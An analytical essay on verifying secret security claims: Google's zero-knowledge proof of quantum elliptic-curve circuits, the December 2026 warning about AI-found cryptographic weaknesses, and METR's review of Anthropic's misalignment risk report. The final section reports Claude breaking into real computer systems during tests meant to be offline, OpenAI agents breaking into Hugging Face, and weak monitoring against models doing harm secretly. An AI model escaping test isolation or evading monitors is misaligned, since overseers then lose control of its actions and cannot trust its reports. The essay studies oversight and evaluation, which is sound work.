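The proof was also hard to understand. One of Aaronson's readers complained that Google had proved nothing, because nobody could know what circuit the hash belonged to. The reader withdrew the objection after Gidney and another reader explained that the proof connected the hash to a circuit that had passed the tests. Few members of the public will get such an explanation, so for most people the proof is useful only if experts they trust have checked it.

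### Two months of secrecy

On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria in Rennes, published his own circuits, which used nearly as few qubits as Google's and slightly fewer gates.

| Circuit for one addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
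| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) explains the method in full and provides the code. Adding points requires a kind of division, which normally takes a lot of memory. Schrottenloher's circuit records the steps of the division in a compact list, then replays them to get the result. He took this idea from a paper Google's researchers had published, on a different problem, months before their announcement. Gidney confirmed that the key ideas were the same as his own, and said he had not expected the secret to last the year.

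Gidney says such secrets get out because announcing a hidden solution attracts many more people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. He adds that the announcement also lets criminals and governments know whom to threaten for the details. Google's exact figures helped other researchers too, by giving them a target and a way to tell when they had reached it.

An open contest then improved on Google's result. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 100 people, working with AI agents, competed to build the circuit with the lowest score, calculated by multiplying qubits by gates. A program tested and scored every entry, and contestants could build on each other's work. By 26 July the best score was less than half of Google's. The contest's task was slightly easier than Google's, but a version adapted to the full attack needed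 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, fewer of each than Google's, although the two teams' counting rules differ. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both this paper and Google's. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that by October another entry had reached 893 qubits without exceeding Google's limit on gates.

The contest points to a weakness in the method that will probably get worse. Someone else is likely to find a secret sooner if it is easier to check automatically. Google could prove its claim because a program can distinguish good circuits from bad ones, and the same kind of program lets AI systems try many designs and keep those that score best. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, used this approach to improve circuits for eight tasks, including the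 division that Google's circuit depends on.

### Whether others should copy Google

Babbush and Neven urged other researchers to adopt the method. They argue that it gives defenders the number they need for planning, along with evidence for it, without giving attackers instructions. Google's audience could check the central claim themselves, whereas Colin Powell's listeners had to take his word for the quality of his sources when he accused Iraq of having weapons. Even two months of secrecy can be useful if people can repair the flaw in that time, as the makers of DNS software largely did in 2008.

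Replacing elliptic curve cryptography will take years, and no attacker had a machine that could run the circuit. The circuit therefore stopped being secret long before most users could have switched, and long before secrecy could have protected anyone. Google's announcement gave no date for publishing the circuits, although coordinated disclosure normally ends with publication. Trail of Bits argues that defenders will eventually need the details and that a proof cannot replace them.

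Symbolic Software complains that the method limits scientists too, turning them from auditors, who can look for mistakes and improvements anywhere, into people who can only confirm a claim someone else has chosen. It also worries that less trustworthy organisations could follow the precedent and use the method to present a narrow result as a broad one. Schrottenloher's open circuits removed much of this difficulty. Ivezic (2026) notes in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that security teams could then check the estimates directly, and that most of the remaining uncertainty was about hardware.

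Aaronson at first compared Google's decision to that of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the result. The cryptographers he most respected disagreed and told him that decades of experience had taught them to publish. Gidney has come to the same view. "We should just publish openly," he wrote after Schrottenloher's paper appeared.

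Ivezic, a consultant who sells help with the switch to quantum-resistant encryption, argues in *The Coming CRQC Blackout* that companies and governments will stop announcing such results at all. Unannounced results can stay secret much longer. British intelligence invented the main ideas of modern public-key encryption in the early 1970s and kept them classified until 1997. But keeping a result entirely secret warns nobody. Ivezic also fears that once people expect the best results to be secret, frauds will use secrecy to excuse their lack of evidence. Full publication would have been better for this warning. A zero-knowledge proof makes more sense when an attack is already practical, a repair is weeks away and the warner commits to a date for releasing the details.

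### Claims that a program can check

To use Google's method, someone giving a warning needs a program that can check the secret and return yes or no. The method works best for claims to have something, such as a circuit of a certain size or an input that makes a named piece of software crash. Researchers had tried it on known software flaws before Google used it for a new attack. It works badly for many claims about AI.

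| Claim | What a program could check |
|---|---|
| We have an input that crashes this software | whether the software crashes |
| Our model answered 80% of these questions correctly | the score, but not whether the questions measure danger |
| This model may deceive its users | nothing, until someone defines a test |
| This model will help someone carry out an attack | nothing, since it depends on what people do later |

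To check a claim that a model may deceive its users, a program could compare the model's answers with a list of correct ones and count the false statements. But a false statement can be an honest mistake, and deciding whether the model misled someone on purpose takes judgment about its behaviour in context. Choosing the tests is another problem. Google's program could pick random points from the whole curve, so Google could not favour easy ones. There is no complete list of the conversations people will have with a model, so somebody has to choose which ones to test. If a company chose unrepresentative conversations, a proof would confirm the result without revealing the bias.

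A proof could still support part of such a warning. A company could commit in advance to a model and a set of questions, then prove that a score came from them, so that it could not quietly substitute another model. With today's methods, producing a proof takes far more computing than running the program itself, so a proof for a large model would require a very large amount of computing. An outside reviewer would still have to read the conversations and decide whether they showed deception.

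## The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US government announced that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in cryptography in everyday use, and urged a faster switch to newer methods. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries. Neither the government nor the companies named the weak methods or described an attack. Outsiders had only official statements to rely on, whereas Google had published exact figures and a zero-knowledge proof when it withheld its quantum circuits that spring.

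### Rumours and a separate discovery

AI systems had solved several famous mathematical problems that autumn, and people wondered whether the mathematics behind encryption would be next. In late November Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that the AI labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". He predicted that some of their algorithms would break systems in use (Zvi, 2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*).

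Aaronson (2026) was more careful on 27 November in *Every call*, an imaginary telephone conversation with a financial journalist, where he separated what he knew from what he had only heard. He had specific information that the labs would soon release a major theoretical result, which would put no current system in imminent danger. He had also heard endless rumours of more dangerous findings. He took them seriously because earlier rumours about the labs had proved correct, but he had nothing specific to support them.

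Many people ignored the distinction. Zvi thinks that much of the early talk came from misreading Aaronson. By the weekend there were rumours that AI was close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. One critic demanded that Aaronson's university dismiss him. On 1 December the computer scientist Recht (2026) called the talk of AI companies cracking encryption irresponsible rumour-mongering in *Cryptopocalypse*. The next day the government confirmed that the talk had some basis, though nobody in authority has said that AI "cracked" encryption.

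The same weekend, 21 cryptographers from universities and industry launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group to review advances in code-breaking and advise on how to disclose them. Steve Weis, who works at Anthropic, announced it on X. He then had to explain that it was not an Anthropic group and that his post was not a hint (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*).

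The theoretical result came out on 30 November, but its title had already leaked. Charles Hoskinson, who knew about the paper in advance, had posted a hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson (2026) describes in *Now It Can Be Told* how Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess likely titles until one matched the hash. Adding a few random letters to the title before hashing it would have prevented this.

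Anthropic's paper concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The new post-quantum standards rely on hard lattice problems, and they use lattices with extra structure because these allow shorter keys. Anthropic's AI had found a quantum algorithm for some structured lattices, and its running time grows far more slowly than mathematicians had expected. But the computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the algorithm would need a quantum computer larger than the universe. Industry experts told Dille and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption*, that the result showed the need to switch to post-quantum methods faster. This is puzzling, because the algorithm attacks the mathematics behind those methods.

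### What the government and the companies disclosed

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects America's secrets, told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. It said that discoveries by AI companies, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, were "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA and two other federal offices said jointly that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call to switch. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

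British officials confirmed the discovery the next day. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told the Financial Times that it was new and valid but no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The NCSC said the discovery affected algorithms now in use, so it was not the lattice result.

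Late on 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets America's civilian cryptography standards, said in a short statement that it had assessed the research Anthropic had reported and remained confident in the post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). It said nothing specific about the secret findings.

Two days later, Anthropic (2026) issued a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the lattice papers were unrelated.

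| What the government and the companies made public | What they withheld |
|---|---|
| Some cryptography in current use has mathematical weaknesses | Which methods have them |
| Each company found weaknesses separately "in recent months" | How, and exactly when |
| The weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public | How much an attack would cost |
| The post-quantum standards are unaffected, and everyone should switch to them | When the details will appear, if ever |

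News reports on 6 December added no technical details, and the companies did not make clear whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, each finding helps confirm the other. If not, each has less support, and there may be more to repair.

### How a threat can be significant but not immediate

Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two American announcements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true, partly because cryptographers use the word "broken" in an unusual way. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) explains that they call an algorithm broken if it is weaker than they expected, even if nobody can yet use the weakness to read a message.

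The best published attack on elliptic curve cryptography with 256-bit keys needs about 2¹²⁸ steps on ordinary computers. The table shows how long a huge hypothetical machine, performing a billion billion steps a second, would take to find one key if somebody discovered a better attack. The two lower step counts are invented.

| Steps needed | Time to find one key |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ (best published attack) | 11 trillion years |
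| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 2 weeks |

Cryptographers would say either of the better attacks had broken the method. An attack of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would endanger nobody today, but it would be a good reason to replace the method before someone improved the attack. With an attack of 2⁸⁰ steps, a rich government could already steal a few carefully chosen keys, which would be an immediate threat but not a widespread one. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) suggests this reading of the official phrase "immediate and widespread" in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. The public can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

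The danger also depends on how long the information must stay secret. Spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have a better attack. Bellovin points out that the NSA wants to protect some secrets for 75 years or more, whereas he does not much care if someone can read his Amazon purchases by then. An attack that becomes practical in 2040 is therefore a serious problem for the NSA today, but not for most shoppers.

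The wording also changed during the week. On 2 December the agencies denied an "immediate and widespread threat", and on 5 December the companies denied an "immediate threat to the public". The companies' version does not rule out an immediate threat to a bank or a foreign ministry. Small changes like this matter, as they did when officials cut caveats from the Iraq assessments. The agencies could have avoided much of the confusion by stating in one document who was at risk and over what period. Instead, an American official had to reassure Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, that "bank accounts are not being drained" and that people did not need to hoard food.

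### What experts inferred from a list

Valsorda published his reading of the NSA's technical advice on the day it came out. The NSA had told operators to check particularly for methods it had not approved. Its examples included every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521, so they covered P-256, the standard 256-bit curve. They also included a popular signature method based on another curve of about that size. They did not include RSA, an older method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack works on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be no great threat without a big advance in building quantum computers, and the NSA had not mentioned one.

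This would explain why the NSA still accepted P-384. The best published attack on that curve needs about 2¹⁹² steps. If a discovery cut the exponent for every curve by the same proportion, so that 2¹²⁸ became 2⁸⁰, then 2¹⁹² would become 2¹²⁰. The imaginary machine would still need about 42 billion years to run that many steps.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure what the list meant. The NSA had recommended P-384 and large RSA keys before, so he would have expected them on the list even if nobody had found a new attack. He thought a simpler explanation for the hurry was that AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows how long it takes to replace its own systems.

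On the list itself, Hurst has the better argument. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that someone has weakened the 256-bit curves. If the NSA would have published the same list either way, the reader should stay at 40%. But Valsorda also noticed a change of policy. The NSA now allowed a "hybrid" method, which combines an old curve with a new post-quantum method so that an attacker has to break both, although it had previously advised against hybrids. If it would make that concession 60% of the time after losing confidence in the curves, and 30% of the time because it was simply in a hurry, the estimate rises to 57%:

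(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.42 ≈ 57%

On 3 December Schneier added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense. He said this matched what cryptographers had already guessed. The agreement makes the claim more plausible, but if the source was relying on those guesses, the source's report is not separate evidence.

Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, had received a briefing. He wrote on X, "Yes, it's a big deal," and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). This went further than the NSA, which still accepted RSA as a stopgap. Prince may have meant only that people should replace both, which is sensible because a quantum computer would break both. But readers who knew he had been briefed could easily take his advice as a leak. The Financial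 Times later reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used version. Someone who can't reveal a secret needs to make clear which of their statements depend on it, as Aaronson had done on 27 November.

### How far the confirmations go

Whitehouse's confirmation is the best evidence that the discovery is real, because he works for neither the companies nor the American government. But his agency learned of it from the NSA, with which it works closely, and he did not say whether British mathematicians had repeated the attack. In 2002 Britain and America both wrongly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, so their agreement does not guarantee that the discovery is real. A mathematical attack is easier to check than an informant's story, though, since a competent mathematician with the details could test it.

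The Cryptography Incident Review Group would be a more independent reviewer. Outside cryptographers judged the published lattice work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use, and the group posted an assessment within days. Several of its members work on lattices, so they are well qualified to judge the result but also have a stake in it. Other researchers can check the group's verdict because the papers are public, but they could not check a verdict on the secret findings in the same way. When the group began, Otto noted that it had not explained how it would choose cases or publish its conclusions, or whether it had any formal authority. If it reviews secret evidence, it will also need to say who showed it the evidence and whether it saw everything it asked for.

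Anthropic's published results indirectly support the warning. Outsiders could check the cryptographic attacks it published in July 2026, as well as the lattice papers, and this work shows that its models can do serious work in the field. That makes it more believable that the models found a weakness, but it is weaker evidence of how serious the weakness is. Outside reviewers had confirmed most of the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview reported, but often disagreed about their severity.

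If the attack is practical, the companies could prove it directly without revealing the method. A public body could draw a random public key for which nobody knows the private key, and the companies could publish the matching private key. If the attack is still too slow for that, they could break a smaller key that is still larger than any broken before. Either demonstration would reveal which type of cryptography was weak, so the companies would first have to decide whether they could disclose that.

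### Critics and markets

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the people who could explain the danger were staying quiet. As he understood it, those who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing access to the most important event in their field if they spoke. NIST had not linked to its statement from its home page or news pages. That left the NSA as the most useful source of technical information, although many cryptographers regard it as hostile.

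Their suspicion is hard to answer with another official statement. An agency that breaks codes can benefit from keeping a weakness secret, and Soghoian asked whether the NSA had already known about this one. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but only someone with access to American secrets could say whether the NSA had made it earlier. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws it finds. Soghoian thinks the procedure favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

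He also feared a rushed upgrade like the one for the year 2000 bug, but without the years of planning and testing. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, tried to calm people by calling the switch a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Experts told Geller that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026). Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called for publication.

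Cryptocurrency owners had particular reason to want the details, because Bitcoin relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve. Caputo and colleagues report that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged during the week while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. On 3 December the owners of four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since Bitcoin's first year moved 50 bitcoins each to newer kinds of address. The 200 bitcoins were worth about $8.7 million at the price two days later. After the joint statement, Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but it fell back by mid-afternoon. The companies had not said whether Bitcoin's curve was affected, so Bitcoin owners had little new reason for confidence.

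Market prices are poor evidence of how serious the weakness is, since most traders knew no more than anyone else. But the reaction shows a problem with vague warnings, because owners of safe and unsafe systems alike had to guess whether they were affected, while the few people who had been briefed did not.

### What worked in 2008

Dan Kaminsky's handling of the DNS flaw in 2008 is the obvious model for a warning that comes before its explanation. It worked partly because the repair revealed so little about the flaw. A DNS server looking up a website's address accepts the first reply with the right identification number, which is one of 65,536. An attacker could send a forged reply with a guessed number, but after a wrong guess usually had to wait hours to try again, because the server had stored the genuine answer. Kaminsky realised that an attacker could avoid the wait by requesting a series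 of made-up names at the same site. Each name allowed a new guess, and a successful forgery could also carry a false address for the whole site.

The repair made servers also choose a random port number for each question, so an attacker had to guess two numbers at once. This made the attack thousands of times harder, but it also made every other kind of forged reply harder, so the repair alone did not reveal what Kaminsky had found. Similarly, telling everyone in 2026 to adopt post-quantum methods revealed little about the weakness. The NSA revealed more when it listed which old methods were acceptable in the meantime.

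| | DNS flaw, 2008 | Cryptographic weaknesses, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the warner name the affected system? | Yes | No |
| Did the warner set a date for the details? | Yes, after 30 days | No |
| Who vouched for the warning? | DNS experts and a former sceptic | American and British officials |
| What was the remedy? | A software update, ready on the day | New algorithms, which take years to install everywhere |
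| What had outsiders worked out? | The whole attack, within 13 days | A likely target, on the first day |

The companies could have briefed a few respected sceptics, as Kaminsky briefed Thomas Ptacek, and let them say publicly whether they were convinced. Such briefings can leak, and Kaminsky's did, but by then many servers already had the repair. A similar leak in 2026 would come years before most organisations could finish switching.

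The biggest difference is how long the remedy takes. Installing a software update takes minutes, but replacing a basic part of the internet can take decades. In 2008 the American government ordered its agencies to adopt DNSSEC, a more thorough protection that lets a computer check the signature on a DNS answer, by December 2009. Nearly 17 years after that deadline, Hurst notes, NIST can still find federal websites without it. Kaminsky could promise to explain everything in a month because most of the damage would be preventable by then. Nobody can responsibly make the same promise about a weakness in cryptography that hospitals and power stations may still be using in 2031.

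### Whether silence was justified

The case for hiding the method is strong. Publishing a practical attack would immediately expose messages that spies have already recorded, because no update can protect those messages. If the attack is not yet practical, publishing it would let others improve it while most systems were still vulnerable.

But the secret probably won't last. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and Anthropic and OpenAI warned that research labs also exist outside America. Both said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. The Information reported that OpenAI also told its researchers to avoid mathematics that could break such cryptography. Schneier expected that to help for only a few months, until freely available models caught up. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies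 quoted in their defence, argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Hiding the names of the weak methods is harder to justify. Defenders need these names to decide what to replace first, and a bank that cannot install post-quantum signatures by next month could move to P-384 in the meantime. The NSA has already recommended this to those who know how to read its guidance. Foreign intelligence services have such readers, but a small hospital may not. Officially naming the curves would help attackers somewhat, because they could stop spending time on other methods. But Valsorda and Schneier have already pointed to P-256 in public, so that help is probably small compared with the value of clear instructions to defenders.

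The companies could also have told the public more about their own conduct. They said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" but withheld the dates that would let anyone judge this. They could have named a day on which they would reconsider what to release, and published a hash commitment to a dated report, with random letters added. The commitment would have stopped them from improving their story later, and it would not have helped an attacker.

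The advice itself was open to some doubt. Schneier was at first surprised that the NSA recommended post-quantum methods, because cryptographers have studied them for less time and AI might find weaknesses in them more easily. Anthropic's lattice result made that worry concrete. Valsorda instead took it as reassurance that the labs were examining the new standards and had found only a theoretical attack. He may be right, but the labs have since shown that they do not publish everything they find. Hybrids are the best choice for messages that must stay secret, because a message is safe as long as either method remains unbroken.

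### What the companies' early switch proves

Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, starting with critical systems. This promise is better evidence of sincerity than a warning alone. A hurried switch takes up engineers' time and can cause outages, so companies that privately thought the weaknesses trivial would have less reason to promise one. The companies that signed the open letter on cyberattacks that August had made no such commitment.

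The promise costs the companies less than it appears to, however, because both would have had to switch eventually and are paying only to do it sooner. They also gain a reputation for caution, which is especially valuable to Anthropic because it had first sold shares to the public on 19 November. And a company might choose the same deadline simply because it expected AI to find some weakness soon. The promise is therefore fairly good evidence that the companies are worried, but weak evidence that they are right about this discovery, since people can be sincere and wrong, as Colin Powell's colleagues were about Iraq.

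Britain's response shows how little can be inferred from such dates. The NCSC knew about the discovery and still kept to its 2025 timetable, under which organisations should finish the most important work by the start of 2031. The danger may be less urgent than the companies' haste suggests, or the dates may differ because the British timetable covers complicated equipment in thousands of organisations, while Anthropic and OpenAI control most of their own software and can move much faster.

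By July 2027, anyone with the right software will be able to check whether the companies have kept their promise to replace the old cryptography on their public websites, though not on their internal systems. Connecting to a website reveals which method it uses to agree on a key and which kind of signature is on its certificate. A tester can also offer only the old methods and see whether the site rejects the connection.

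## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI relied on government officials to vouch for their secret findings about encryption. For evidence about its own models, Anthropic had already tried an outside reviewer, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems to inform the public about their risks. On 20 October 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's latest risk report on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

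### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic published the report on 14 August. It covers the period up to 15 July and assesses models including Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Companies that warn about their products are usually suspected of exaggerating, but this rating was more a reassurance than a warning, so the concern is that Anthropic may have understated the danger.

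Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the case in eight claims, most of which fall into three lines of defence:

- The models are unlikely to be good at doing harm secretly.
- They are unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways that Anthropic has not noticed.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm.

Suppose each of the three lines of defence has a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently. The chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. A reader who trusts only the first would put the chance of failure at 10%. Two people can therefore agree that a risk is low and still disagree widely about how safe the situation is.

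### What METR concluded

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

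METR's "low" verdict rests on the models' limited capability, so it can't be assumed to hold for a stronger model released later. Anthropic listed among the report's limitations that its models might be better at causing harm secretly than it believed, and that their abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

The doubt about methods is also serious, because if a method would probably rate the risk as low even when it was high, a low rating is little evidence of safety.

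### What readers can learn from the withheld examples

METR told the public which conclusion the secret examples supported without describing the examples. Details of what a monitoring system misses could help someone evade it, so there may have been a good reason to withhold them.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that the monitoring is weak. If it is weak, a reviewer who sees the secret evidence has a 60% chance of reporting that it made things look worse. If the monitoring is sound, the chance is 10%. After such a report, the reader's estimate should double:

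(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.30 = 80%

If the reviewer reports nothing of the kind, the estimate should fall to 23%. The table shows what happens if the company blocks sound and mistaken criticism equally often.

| Share of critical statements the company blocks | Belief that monitoring is weak, after criticism | Belief if no criticism appears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 23% |
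| Half | 80% | 33% |
| All | – | 40% |

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review and to redact any part of it, but did neither. METR said it made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and altered no conclusions. Its criticism of the monitoring is therefore about as believable as it would be if Anthropic had no right to veto the review. A veto right does, however, make a reviewer's silence less reassuring. METR said the monitoring was weaker but did not say by how much.

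### What METR could see

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusions, but not whether Anthropic had left something out of that version too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he trusted the August report only if Anthropic had not silently omitted the worst.

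METR had received more information for some earlier reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and its own internal review, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. In March 2026, METR saw five passages missing from the public version of another report and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

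Preparing evidence for an outsider can reveal mistakes before the outsider has read any of it. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

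### Who controls the redactions

On 15 October, five days before the misalignment review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. In November METR published two documents based on much wider access. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), is about the danger that AI will take over AI research and speed it up.

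| | Misalignment review, October | Research automation, November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The private report and extensive other data |
| Main conclusions | Anthropic could veto publication | METR could share them freely |
| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Verdict | Risk low, report inadequate | Risk low, but Anthropic's early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

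METR saw more in November, and the public saw a smaller share of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said its redactions targeted information that could speed up other AI developers. That may be a good safety reason as well as a commercial one, but readers can't tell which mattered more. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. This gave readers a protection that readers of the 2002 white paper on Iraq lacked, since they didn't know that officials had cut the doubts out of it.

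The company still decides what to remove. It would be better if someone without a stake in the company settled disputed redactions, and if the company had to say whether each one was meant to protect the public from attackers or the company from competitors.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra writes that outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it is tough or friendly. Cotra's example is METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, for which METR published enough evidence for careful readers to interpret it themselves. By that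 standard, readers have to take a lot of the November assessment on trust.

### Money and friendships

METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work. It depends on donations, and in 2025 it was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work for 2026 (METR, 2025). AI companies do, however, give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

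Accenture, a consulting firm that will also place evaluators inside Anthropic, has a plainer conflict of interest. Anthropic is paying Accenture, whose business includes helping other companies adopt AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

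Independence also depends on personal ties. Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR could not meet the rules for accountants, who would generally have to withdraw from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but naming the reviewers of each report and excluding anyone with a close tie to the company would do more to protect its independence.

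### Competence and unwelcome findings

METR has been testing leading models since 2023, and few organisations have as much experience, but the state of the science limits what any reviewer can conclude. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the whole field's methods and independence, and Cotra writes that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A skilled reviewer may therefore be able to say that the evidence is inadequate but not how large the risk is.

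METR has repeatedly published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected that the sample was too small and that the summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone.

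In May, October and November, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the risk was low. An honest reviewer would do this if the risk really was low, but so would a timid one who was willing to fault the methods but not to call Anthropic dangerous. The best evidence against timidity so far is that in November METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether it had crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set. A harder test will come if METR ever concludes that a model's risk is high.

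### Whether staff can talk to reviewers

If employees are afraid to voice doubts, an AI company's reviewer may never hear them, just as Margaret Henoch's doubts about Curveball never reached Colin Powell. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

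The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

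Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the policies and the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job includes talking to METR could still pass on something the company had forbidden. Whoever is right, if other employees are unsure what they may tell a reviewer, they are safest saying little, and the reviewer then learns less from hearing no complaints. A company could reduce this problem by setting a written rule on what staff may share and letting someone outside the company decide whether an employee has broken it. The reviewer could also report how many employees it interviewed and whether managers were present.

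### Evaluators who work inside the company

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions as people make them and question employees directly. That would address the main weakness of the October review. But Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

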